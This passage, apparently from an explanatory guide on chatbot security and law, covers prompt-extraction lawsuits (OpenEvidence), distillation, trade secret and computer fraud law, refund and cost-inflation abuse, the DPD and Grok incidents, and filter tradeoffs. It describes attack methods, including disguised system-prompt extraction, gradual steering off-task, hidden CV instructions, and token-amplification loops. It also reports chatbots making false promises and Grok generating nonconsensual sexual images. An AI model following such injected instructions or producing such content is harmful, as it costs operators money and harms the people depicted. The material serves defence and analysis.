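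The prompts often looked harmless. In Anthropic's example, the user tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, as an honest customer might. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability, arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. It says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

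These details make the accusation fairly credible, but they come from a company that competes with the labs it accuses, and its post includes no reply from them. Anthropic also says that the resellers mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so the totals depend on how well it separated the two. It uses the findings to argue for US limits on chip exports, claiming that the labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Establishing that would take evidence of how much the answers improved the student models, which the number of exchanges doesn't provide.

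OpenAI's disclosure supports Anthropic's claim about DeepSeek, since the two companies describe similar conduct on separate systems. Just Security treats the disclosure as corroboration of Anthropic's, but it does not support the claims about Moonshot and MiniMax, which account for nearly all of Anthropic's total.

### Where benchmarking ends

Companies also question rivals' models to find out how good they are. According to Beck Reed Riden, Elon Musk admitted in court in 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. He said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate your own.

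Benchmarking and distillation can look identical to the company that answers the questions, because both involve large sets of structured prompts and saved replies. A rival might benchmark its own bot by sending the retailer's assistant 500 customer complaints every month and comparing the two sets of answers. If the rival then trains its bot on the saved answers, it has distilled the assistant, but the retailer's logs will be the same. A very large volume of questions, or a sudden move to each new model, suggests training but doesn't prove it.

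OpenEvidence, an American company with a medical chatbot for doctors, has proposed a different boundary. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) compares benchmarking to buying a competitor's soda and tasting it. The company argues that prompt injection is like sneaking into the factory for the recipe, because the attacker wants the product's hidden inputs rather than its ordinary outputs.

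This works reasonably well for system prompts. But the ten price questions produce only ordinary outputs, as does most distillation, so both would count as tasting the soda under OpenEvidence's test. Developers therefore rely on their terms of service to forbid distillation. OpenAI's terms prohibit using its outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", according to Beck Reed Riden, and Anthropic's contain similar restrictions.

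### OpenEvidence against Pathway Medical

OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, and its co-founder Louis Mullie on 26 February 2025. PacerMonitor (2025) lists the case in the federal court for Massachusetts under Judge Myong Joun.

OpenEvidence gives healthcare professionals free, unlimited use of its chatbot. To register, they enter a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number that the US government assigns to healthcare providers. At the time of the complaint, members of the public could ask two questions a week and got a version with a smaller dataset. OpenEvidence made these allegations:

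- In September 2024, Mullie registered with the NPI of a real medical professional in Florida.
- On 9 November, he sent dozens of messages designed to extract the system prompt. Some began with a question about a drug and then asked for the chatbot's instructions. Others used medical words as code for "instructions".
- Pathway accessed the chatbot again after OpenEvidence sent a letter on 19 December demanding that it stop.
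- Pathway obtained at least some proprietary information and used it to improve its own product.

OpenEvidence made the last allegation only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they suspect something but can't yet show it. Its complaint quotes Mullie's messages but not the chatbot's replies.

According to Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), there was one 15-minute chat, and the chatbot kept answering that the question was outside its scope. Pathway says Mullie used his real name and email address, and that as a Canadian doctor he had no NPI. It also accuses OpenEvidence of the same conduct, saying that OpenEvidence's technical lead of engineering had registered with Pathway as a physician.

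Both accounts leave something out. Pathway describes the allegation as entering a "non-valid" number, which is milder than using a real person's. It also argues that Mullie could have typed the same messages on the public site without an account, but at two questions a week, the eight messages OpenEvidence quotes would have taken him a month. OpenEvidence never described the system prompt in enough detail to show what was valuable about it, even in a sealed filing.

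Perko's *Trade Secrets and AI* reports that OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint in August 2025 alleging an "elaborate conspiracy". Sources disagree about what happened next. Chambers' *Will AI Upend IP?* (2026), a legal guide by lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges, reports that the suit was dismissed after the telehealth company Doximity bought Pathway. But Pathway was also a party to a settlement in October 2026. Most likely, the separate suit ended and the dispute with Pathway continued as part of a second case, against Doximity.

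### The suits against Doximity and Vera Health

OpenEvidence brought that second case in Massachusetts in June 2025. It accused Doximity of targeting its "crown jewel" source code, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. The allegations again included impersonating doctors. In September, Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition."

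Doximity also filed counterclaims for false advertising and defamation. In November, according to Bloomberg Law, OpenEvidence called them "fatally deficient" and said Doximity wanted to distract from what it called Doximity's "own admitted misconduct". Later that month, Law360 reported, two rivals told the judge that OpenEvidence had used the courts for a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation".

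OpenEvidence reportedly dropped its trade secret claims against Doximity. In early 2026, Judge Stearns reportedly let it proceed with claims for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep without paying. When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so an order like this isn't a finding that Doximity did anything wrong.

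The case then moved towards trial but did not reach it. Manganis (2026), in *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*, reported that OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the court on 15 October 2026 that they had settled in principle. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported the settlement five days later.

OpenEvidence filed its third suit in northern California, also in June 2025, against Veracity Health, which makes a product called Vera Health, and its co-founder Taieb Bennani. The fullest account is *OpenEvidence vs Vera Health*, a blog post by iatroX, another company in the same market. OpenEvidence reportedly alleged more than 600 attempts to access its platform by impersonating healthcare professionals, and said that the defendants used what they extracted to build a competing product. The parties told the court on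 31 October 2025 that they had settled. They didn't publish the terms, and no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

### Trade secret law and a chatbot that answers

The main federal law on the subject is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A company that sues under it has to show three things about the information:

1. It has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.
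2. The company took reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. The defendant acquired it by improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent, and knew or had reason to know that somebody had obtained it improperly.

The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, which is easy to show for a website. Improper means include misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. The Act expressly permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it.

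Companies can sell software and still keep its source code secret, because the source is hard to recover from the version customers receive. Chambers points out that a system prompt lacks this protection, since the chatbot may reveal it when asked. A court could decide that anything available by asking is readily ascertainable.

Legal experts were sceptical of OpenEvidence's claim from the start. In Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), the law professor James Grimmelmann called extracting system prompts "a widely practiced form of AI reverse engineering". He also doubted that the prompts were worth much, since they were a thin layer of instructions on top of an existing model. Camilla Hrdy, another law professor, said that a company can't turn something it releases to the public into a trade secret by banning reverse engineering.

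The other side of the argument starts from a 1970 case in which a competitor's hired photographer flew over a chemical plant DuPont was building and took pictures. An appeals court held that this could be improper even though nobody had trespassed. On this view, a company has to take reasonable precautions but doesn't have to defeat every clever trick. Eric Goldman, a third law professor, told Bloomberg Government that a court will at some point find that a developer did enough, even if someone can still get around its defences.

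OpenEvidence says it took several precautions: only a handful of employees could see the system prompt, all staff signed confidentiality agreements, and the company trained the model to resist injection. Chambers suggests that courts may come to expect more from companies with public chatbots, such as testing for extraction, keeping logs and recording how they respond to a leak.

This can conflict with OWASP's advice to assume that outsiders can discover anything in the hidden context. If an operator's security policy says "treat the prompt as public", a competitor's lawyer may cite that sentence as evidence that the operator did not try to keep the prompt secret. With a carefully worded policy, the retailer can try to keep its prompt confidential while making sure that nothing dangerous happens if it leaks.

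### The reverse-engineering defence

Perko, a lawyer who used GPT-5 to help draft the article, summarises Pathway Medical's motion as arguing that prompting a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. The trade secret part of the motion argues more narrowly that OpenEvidence failed to identify a secret, that Pathway acquired nothing, and that the Act's definition of misappropriation doesn't cover failed attempts. The Act does let courts issue injunctions against threatened misappropriation, which may be why OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had "acquired or threatened to acquire" its prompt.

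The broader defence still naturally suits anyone who has extracted a prompt from a public chatbot, since they used the product as offered, studied its answers and drew conclusions. It is weaker for someone who lied to get access, because misrepresentation is an improper means. It may also be weaker for someone who agreed to terms that forbid extraction, though how far such terms matter is unsettled. Breaking a contractual ban on reverse engineering doesn't obviously turn a permitted method into theft.

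The scale of the questioning could also matter. Beck Reed Riden discusses *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a bot collected more than 43 million quotes from a public insurance website in four days, about 124 per second. The appeals court held that taking so much data with a bot could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. It added that collecting quotes by hand was "unlikely ever to constitute improper means".

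That reasoning would help Anthropic more than the retailer, because millions of automated exchanges resemble the insurance bot's activity, while ten price questions are more like a person looking up quotes. But the bot copied entries from a database, so it obtained part of what it was accused of taking, whereas a distilled student has its own parameters and only behaves like the teacher. A court would have to accept that the teacher's learned abilities are a secret and that answering the public's questions doesn't disclose them. Copyright may not help either, because distillation copies how a system behaves and not a particular text.

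A plaintiff also needs specific facts about what the defendant took. In June 2026, a judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit over an engineer whom OpenAI had interviewed, because xAI had alleged only that OpenAI passively received information. The next month, OpenAI asked for just over $1 million in legal fees, according to Beck Reed Riden. Someone who questions a chatbot isn't passive, so that part of the ruling wouldn't protect them. The need for specific facts is a bigger obstacle for the chatbot's operator, which often can't tell what a rival inferred from the answers.

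### Computer fraud and contract

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. OpenEvidence's claim depends on the part that applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information by doing so. A company that sues usually also needs to show at least $5,000 in losses.

An open chat window is a poor basis for such a claim. Pathway Medical cites *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which a federal appeals court in California distinguished public web pages from those behind a login. It also cites the same court's earlier decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) for the rule that breaking a website's terms of use isn't enough alone. Neither decision binds a court in Massachusetts. The second could also hurt Pathway, because the court held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook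 after receiving a letter telling it to stop, and OpenEvidence alleges that Pathway did much the same.

OpenEvidence has a stronger case than the retailer would because of its registration form. If the full version was open only to people with a valid NPI, entering someone else's number looks like gaining access under a false identity. Chambers anticipates the reply that requiring a number anyone can easily find effectively leaves access unrestricted.

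Pathway's argument that it obtained nothing is also weaker under the CFAA than under trade secret law, because the CFAA refers to "information", which doesn't have to be secret. An ordinary medical answer might count. OpenEvidence claimed losses of well over $5,000 from investigating and blocking the accounts. Pathway replied that the law covers harm to computers and data, and that the cost of blocking a competitor doesn't qualify.

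OpenEvidence also invoked the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In response, Pathway Medical quotes a passage from a 2024 US Copyright Office report concluding that the relevant section doesn't prevent certain research using adversarial prompts. This helps Pathway, but studying a competitor isn't the same as AI safety research.

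Contract law is probably the simplest route for most operators, because a contract can forbid things that no statute does. Under Massachusetts law, the company has to show that there was an agreement, that the defendant broke it, and that the breach caused harm. Each of these can fail:

- **Agreement.** Courts are reluctant to enforce terms that a visitor never had to accept. A retailer with a link to its terms at the bottom of the page may have no contract with the people who use its chat. A box that users have to tick is much better evidence.
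- **Breach.** The terms have to cover what the defendant did. In describing the breach, OpenEvidence quotes clauses against impersonation, automated access and circumventing protective measures. The first fits the NPI allegation well. Whether a typed question circumvents a protective measure is much less clear.
- **Harm.** If the chatbot refused every request, it is hard to say what the company lost.

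### What each route would mean for the retailer

If a rival asks the ten price questions in the public chat, the retailer has almost no claim. Every bulk buyer learns the same prices, the rival didn't bypass a login, and it may never have agreed to any terms. The retailer also can't easily prove harm if someone could have worked out the same information by phoning the shop and using a calculator.

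A rival that gets the public assistant to repeat its system prompt takes more legal risk. The 15% rule has commercial value, and customers can't see it written down. The outcome would depend on whether the court regarded the request as reverse engineering and on what the retailer had done to prevent the disclosure.

The retailer would have its strongest legal case against a rival that used a stolen staff login to question an internal version of the assistant. The rival would have used a false identity to get past a real access barrier, so trade secret and computer fraud law would both apply fairly easily, almost regardless of how the prompts were worded.

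Distillation through thousands of false accounts falls somewhere between these. The accounts are evidence of deception, and the terms of service usually forbid the conduct. But the company would have difficulty identifying the trade secret and then enforcing a judgment. Sarah Tishler, a trade secrets lawyer quoted by Beck Reed Riden, notes that much of this activity happens outside the United States, where an American court can do little about it.

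### What the settlements left undecided

The OpenEvidence suits settled without a ruling on whether a system prompt can be a trade secret when the chatbot might disclose it, or whether asking the chatbot for it can be improper. It also remains open whether requiring a professional's ID number is enough to make a free service private. A court reportedly allowed the computer fraud claim against Doximity to continue, which suggests that such a claim can survive an early challenge but doesn't establish what the plaintiff would have to prove at trial.

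Distillation could also create legal risk for operators who have never queried a rival's model. Suppose the retailer builds its next assistant on a free, downloadable model, and it later emerges that the model's developer distilled it from a competitor's. The retailer did none of the copying, but trade secret law also covers people who use a secret when they had reason to know that someone obtained it improperly. Beck Reed Riden advises companies that build on other developers' models to check where those models came from. After the public accusations of February 2026, a company that uses a model from one of the accused labs would find it harder to say that it had no reason to check the model's origins.

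## Misusing a chatbot's functions, budget and output

While a competitor questions the retailer's assistant to learn something, other people want it to do something for them, such as write an essay, promise a discount, pay a refund or give a reply worth screenshotting and posting. They don't need the retailer's secrets, and some of them aren't attackers.

### Essays, promises and refunds

Only a sentence in the system prompt keeps the assistant from writing school essays. A user can try to override that sentence by direct injection, but moving off-task gradually is often easier. Suppose a customer asks how many lamps would light a hall nine metres long. He then asks for a formula that works for any room, then for a short program that applies the formula, and then for help with a different program for his coursework. The last request is plainly off-task, but the retailer would struggle to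 write a rule for where the assistant should stop, because the first two answers were good customer service.

A user can also steer a chatbot towards a false promise over the course of a conversation. For example, the user can get it to accept a rule, such as agreeing to whatever the customer proposes, and then propose a price. *Real-world attacks on LLM applications*, an article by Vissers for the security company Blue41, reports that in 2023 customers got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to offer vehicles for $1. The article mentions no sale at that price. This was an attack, though a playful one, because the customers knew that cars don't cost a dollar. A dealership can prevent such offers by having ordinary code supply every price.

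A chatbot's promise costs the company money only if somebody honours it, but when the chatbot has a tool for issuing refunds, the company loses money immediately. A user who describes an intact lamp as cracked gets a $40 refund, since staff only review refunds above $100. If the code checks each refund separately and never adds them up, the same user can claim for the lamp's base on Monday and its shade on Thursday.

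OWASP classifies such cases as Excessive Agency, which Infosecurity Magazine attributes to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. The retailer's assistant would have too much functionality if its order-lookup tool could also change delivery addresses, and too many permissions if its refund tool worked on any customer's order. The assistant acts autonomously when it pays refunds under $100 without human approval, and the retailer may reasonably decide that this saves more money than it loses. Operators can limit functionality, permissions and autonomy in the code around the model.

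A misused tool action can look ordinary. In the Gemini calendar attack, which researchers disclosed in January 2026, the assistant only created a calendar event, something users routinely ask it to do. Vissers describes another attack, in which commands hidden in a shared SharePoint file made Microsoft's Copilot send requests to other software on the attacker's behalf.

Vissers cites a study in which the security company Kaspersky searched the open internet for hidden prompts and collected hundreds. Some came from job seekers, including one whose text told ChatGPT to describe him as one of the world's best Python developers. David C's example of a CV with hidden instructions therefore has real counterparts, though finding the text doesn't show that any recruiter's system obeyed it. A candidate like this wants to influence the system's decision rather than extract data.

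Tools can also do damage when nobody tries to misuse them. Infosecurity Magazine's definition of Excessive Agency covers harmful actions caused by unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, and of these, only manipulation requires an attacker. In experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, some assistants wrote to an outside supplier because they applied a genuine permission too broadly.

### An honest customer and a wrong answer

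The best-known legal case about a chatbot's promise, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), also involved no attacker. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, decided it. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the site, which said the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

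Moffatt booked flights in both directions and applied for the lower fare on 17 November, well within the 90 days. In February, after more emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. It required proof of five things:

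1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. What it told Moffatt was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It was negligent in saying so.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. The reliance caused a loss.

The commercial relationship was enough to establish the duty of care. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that the customer's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't.

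The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares and taxes it lists actually give C$670.88. Two of its sums are out by ten dollars each, both in the airline's favour.)

The decision doesn't support Vissers's description of the reply as a hallucination, an answer invented by an LLM. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The conversation took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a mistaken prewritten reply seems at least as likely. Either way, it was an ordinary error, and its cause made no difference to Air Canada's liability.

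The case is a weak guide to how a better-prepared operator would do, because Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy, so its contractual defence failed for lack of proof. An operator that showed customers clear terms and submitted them as evidence might do better, at least where the law lets it limit its liability this way. It would still have to explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.

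The five requirements help distinguish Moffatt from the Chevrolet customers, because someone who manipulates a chatbot into offering a car for a dollar can hardly claim to have reasonably relied on the offer.

The retailer would find this harder to judge from a screenshot. Suppose three customers each send it a screenshot of the same sentence from the assistant, promising a full refund on a lamp for 90 days, although the real policy allows far less. Anna asked a plain question, and the model confused the lamp's terms with another product's. Ben spent twenty minutes coaxing the assistant into making the promise. Carla also asked a plain question, but a supplier had planted the promise in its product sheet. Anna and Carla could both make Moffatt's argument, and Ben probably couldn't. The retailer can tell the three cases apart only if it has kept the full context windows. If it assumes that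 customers tricked the assistant into every wrong promise, it will refuse to pay people it may well owe.

Some customers fall between Anna and Ben. A woman who asks three times whether that is really the best price, and finally gets 40% off, has haggled as she might with a shop assistant. OWASP's definition of prompt injection might cover her messages, since they led to behaviour the developer didn't intend. But calling this an attack seems an exaggeration, because the fault lies in an assistant that was free to invent a 40% discount.

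OWASP treats wrong answers as a separate risk, Misinformation, and security staff seem to worry about it too little. According to Invicti, practitioners voted it near the bottom of the 2026 list, but recorded incidents put it near the top, the widest such gap for any risk on the list. Wrong answers can do more harm when the assistant has tools. If an assistant with a refund tool wrongly treated a 90-day refund as valid, it would pay it. The customer would have no reason to complain, so the retailer might not discover the mistake until somebody checked the accounts.

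### One thousand requests for $30 or $2,500

Misuse also raises what the retailer pays for the model itself, because the model's developer charges for every token the model reads or writes. Suppose the price is a flat $10 per million tokens, although real prices usually differ between input and output. If someone uses the chatbot to write a school essay, the exchange might total 4,000 tokens, including the system prompt and everything else in the context window, and cost four cents. One such essay isn't worth much effort to prevent, but the cost becomes a problem when someone writes a script to send requests repeatedly.

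The retailer limits everyone to a fixed number of requests, which it chose with ordinary customers in mind. A typical question comes to about 3,000 tokens, including the hidden context and the reply. An attacker stays within the limit but pastes in a huge block of text each time, so that every request comes to 50,000 tokens. One thousand of these requests cost

$$1{,}000 \times 50{,}000 \times \frac{\$10}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$500$$

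One thousand ordinary questions cost $30, and the limit treats the two the same.

Capping the length of messages would stop this version, but a short message can cost even more. When the assistant uses a tool, the model runs again on the whole window plus the tool's result. If the window starts with *c* tokens, each result adds *d* more and the model runs *k* times, it processes a total of

$$T = kc + d\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

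The second term grows with the square of the number of runs, because the model rereads the earlier results on every run. If an attacker asks the assistant to look up a long list of orders one by one and compare them, that one message uses 250,000 tokens with *c* at 3,000, *d* at 1,000 and 20 runs.

| 1,000 requests of this kind | Tokens per request | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 3,000 | $30 |
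| Long pasted text | 50,000 | $500 |
| Short messages that set off 20 model runs | 250,000 | $2,500 |

Many developers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, which would reduce the last figure. Even with that discount, the number of requests would be a poor guide to their cost.

OWASP's category for this is Unbounded Consumption. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as an application allowing excessive and uncontrolled use of its model, which lets attackers disrupt the service, run up unsustainable bills or clone the model. The category rose from tenth place to sixth in the 2026 list. Invicti reports that the new entry shifts the emphasis from knocking a service offline to the gap in cost between attacker and operator, since attackers can trigger expensive computation "at negligible cost to themselves". The gap widens when a model writes out long reasoning before it answers,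 handles images or uses chains of connected tools.

The new entry therefore asks for more than a limit on requests. Invicti lists its remedies as cost controls that count tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers for agents, which are pieces of code that halt an agent when it exceeds some limit. The retailer could use all of them:

- **A token quota.** Each account gets 100,000 tokens a day, enough for 33 ordinary questions. The attacker with the pasted text now gets two requests per account, and would need at least 500 accounts to spend $500 in a day.
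- **A circuit breaker.** The code stops the assistant after five model runs on one message. By the formula above, the most that the order-comparison message can use falls from 250,000 tokens to 25,000.
- **A spending cap.** The whole application stops at $50 a day.

The cap is the only one of these that guarantees a maximum bill, but an attacker can use it to shut down the assistant. Fifty dollars pays for 100 of the 50,000-token requests. If the attacker uses enough accounts to get around the quota and gets those requests through at nine in the morning, honest customers have no assistant until midnight. That outage may well be better than a large bill for a shop whose staff can answer the phone, but far worse for a service that people need at night. The retailer could limit the harm by setting aside half the budget for logged-in customers with a recent order.

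OWASP, as quoted by Invicti, includes stolen credentials among the causes. Someone who steals the key that the retailer's code uses to reach the model can send requests straight to the model's developer, bypassing any quotas in the chat software. A cap on the retailer's account with the developer would still apply to those requests.

An ordinary error can produce the same bill without an attack. If the order database goes down and the lookup tool returns an error message, the model may keep repeating the lookup, and the context window grows each time. The circuit breaker works just as well here because it counts model runs, whatever caused them.

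### Content the model allows and the operator doesn't want

In January 2024, a user got the parcel company DPD's chatbot to insult the company. Vissers says someone "tricked" the chatbot and lists the case under prompt injection.

The DPD incident probably wasn't a jailbreak in the narrower sense. Developers have no reason to train models to refuse rude remarks about a delivery company, because a comedian or an angry customer may legitimately want help writing some. The only rule the user had to get past was DPD's own, assuming it had written one. If it hadn't, there was nothing to override, and the failure was a design oversight.

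Either way, the operator has to fix the problem by specifying what its assistant shouldn't write or by checking replies before customers see them, possibly with a separate classifier.

The harm also differs. DPD was publicly embarrassed, but nobody learned anything dangerous, and the user could have written the same insults without a chatbot. They were funny or damaging only because they appeared under the company's name. An operator can reasonably accept a small risk of such embarrassment. The next case harmed people who had never used the chatbot.

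### How many images Grok made

Grok, a chatbot from xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it for an image and it posts the result publicly. Elon Musk owns both companies. On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs, according to a report carried by Newswav. People used it to alter photos of others so that they appeared undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. Most accounts of what followed rely on three counts.

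AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) appeared first, on 5 January. It covers more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests. About half of the images (53%) showed people in minimal attire, and four-fifths of those people appeared to be women. Google's Gemini classified the people in 2% of the images as appearing 18 or younger. This figure includes 18-year-olds, and the published summary doesn't say that all of these images were sexual.

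In a larger check, described in *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, The New York Times ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to identify sexual images. Reporters then reviewed a selection by hand. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women.

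The highest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of them were sexualised, or 65%. The group scaled this up to 3,002,712. It did the same with the 101 sexualised images of children in the sample:

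$$\frac{101}{20{,}000} \times 4{,}600{,}000 \approx 23{,}000$$

The estimate of 23,000 is scaled up from only 101 cases, so chance alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH sorted the images with an AI tool, and sorting mistakes could widen that range. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that CCDH didn't examine the prompts. Its total of 3 million therefore includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of people who don't exist, so it isn't a count of victims. Later writers have sometimes dropped these qualifications. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but an estimate based on 101 cases doesn't support treating that number as a minimum.

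The three studies used different definitions and periods, so their percentages shouldn't match exactly. In all three, between two-fifths and two-thirds of Grok's output during the period studied was sexualised or showed people in very little clothing.

### Hacking or a design choice?

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) quotes a statement in Grok's defence that Grok will refuse to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" may sometimes have unexpected results, and that the company fixes such bugs immediately.

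Clever wording doesn't explain the whole episode, though some users may have needed it to get the worst images. Studies that ignored the prompts can't rule that out. An attack on a safeguard should produce a small share of unusual outputs, because most people use a product in the ordinary way. Here the images attributed to such attacks made up about half the output. X had released a feature for altering photographs of people on request, and people used it for that. Vergnolle says that a few words and a picture were enough.

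Vergnolle, who has studied how EU law applies to the case, concludes that xAI removed Grok's guardrails or never built them, "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She cites reports that, according to internal documents, the safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. She also cites a lawsuit alleging that xAI left out industry-standard safeguards. Claims in a lawsuit aren't findings, and Vergnolle is arguing for tougher enforcement, but missing guardrails explain the volume of images much better than hacking does. The users who made these images are responsible for them, but xAI still chose a permissive design.

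The company's changes also suggest that it did not regard the images as the result of a bug. On 9 January, it restricted the editing of existing images to paying users, which would be an unusual way to fix a bug. Engadget remarks that this turned the problem into a premium feature. On 14 January, the company added limits on undressing real people. According to Taylor Wessing, these reportedly covered requests to Grok's public account on X but not the Grok assistant within X, and blocked some content only in particular countries. Reports the next morning suggested that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear.

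Reuters also found that Grok produced sexualised images of people even when the user said those people hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. A user who says this is hardly acting as an adversarial hacker, because the lack of consent is a reason for the chatbot to refuse.

### What regulators did

The New York Times reports that the images led governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States to start investigations. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal case a week later (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). By its last update on 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties concerning illegal content but hadn't yet decided whether X broke them. If it finds that X did, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying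 worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom could investigate X as a social network where users encountered the images, but it couldn't investigate how people created illegal images in the separate Grok app, even though the same company's technology might have produced the images in both places. Ofcom attributes this limit to gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. SpaceXAI still restricted the app after Ofcom approached the company. It later blocked people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images in the app, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users.

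In January, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission is also investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The investigation had no outcome when she wrote on 3 December.

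That same week, an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs another law when it hasn't yet enforced the one it has. The new ban may also raise the question of design again. *UE prohíbe deepfakes sexuales sin consentimiento y regula apps*, from the Spanish-language news site Mejor Informado, describes the banned systems first as designed to make sexual deepfakes without consent and then as capable of making them. A general image editor with weak safeguards fits the second description much more easily than the first. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services, which doesn't imply that any of them broke the law.

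### Why nobody can write the perfect rule

Grok's worst outputs were easy to classify, but most content is harder because the same words can be fine in one product and unacceptable in another. A scriptwriter needs an assistant that can swear, while a bank whose assistant swore would get bad press. A request to show a woman in a bikini is routine for a swimwear shop whose customers upload pictures of themselves to try things on, but the same request is abuse when sent in reply to a stranger's photograph. The difference is whether the woman agreed, which a model can't determine from the picture.

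The developer of a model used in all these products therefore can't train it to refuse everything that some operator would dislike, and has to leave many decisions to operators. Operators then have to foresee what users will ask for. A lamp retailer, for example, is unlikely to consider insulting poems until it has seen one.

The obvious answer is to refuse whenever there is doubt, but this also turns away honest users. Suppose the retailer's assistant gets 100,000 messages a month, and 100 of them are attempts to make it say something offensive. The retailer can choose between a loose rule and a strict one:

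| Rule | Offensive attempts refused | Honest messages refused |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 70 of 100 | 0.2% of 99,900, or about 200 |
| Strict | 95 of 100 | 2% of 99,900, or about 2,000 |

Moving to the strict rule stops another 25 attempts and turns away about 1,800 more customers, or 72 for each attempt stopped. Those customers might include a man who swears while describing how the lamp burned his hand, or a parent who asks at what temperature the shade would catch fire, a safety question the retailer should want to answer.

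Whether 72 refusals are too many depends on what the extra attempt would have produced. They are clearly too many to prevent one rude poem about lamps, but not to prevent one sexual image of a child, and a photo-editing service should accept a far worse ratio in that case. SpaceXAI made roughly this trade when it restricted the Grok app in January. Ofcom describes the restriction as blocking images of real people in revealing attire, such as bikinis. It applies regardless of consent, so it also blocks a woman from tidying up the background of her own beach photograph.

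## Defences that lower the odds of success

The retailer faces the same choice between a loose rule and a strict one at several points in a message's path. It can inspect text before the model reads it, mark the parts that came from outsiders, use a model trained to put the operator's instructions first, and check the output before a customer sees it or a tool runs. These defences all stop some attacks, but they rely on a trained network, so none gives the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

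### Filters on incoming text

An input filter screens a customer's message or a retrieved document before it reaches the main model. The simplest filters look for phrases from earlier attacks. David C advises caution about these, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Most commercial filters are classifiers, small models trained on examples of attacks and of harmless text. A classifier gives each text a score, and the code blocks any text that scores above a threshold the operator chooses.

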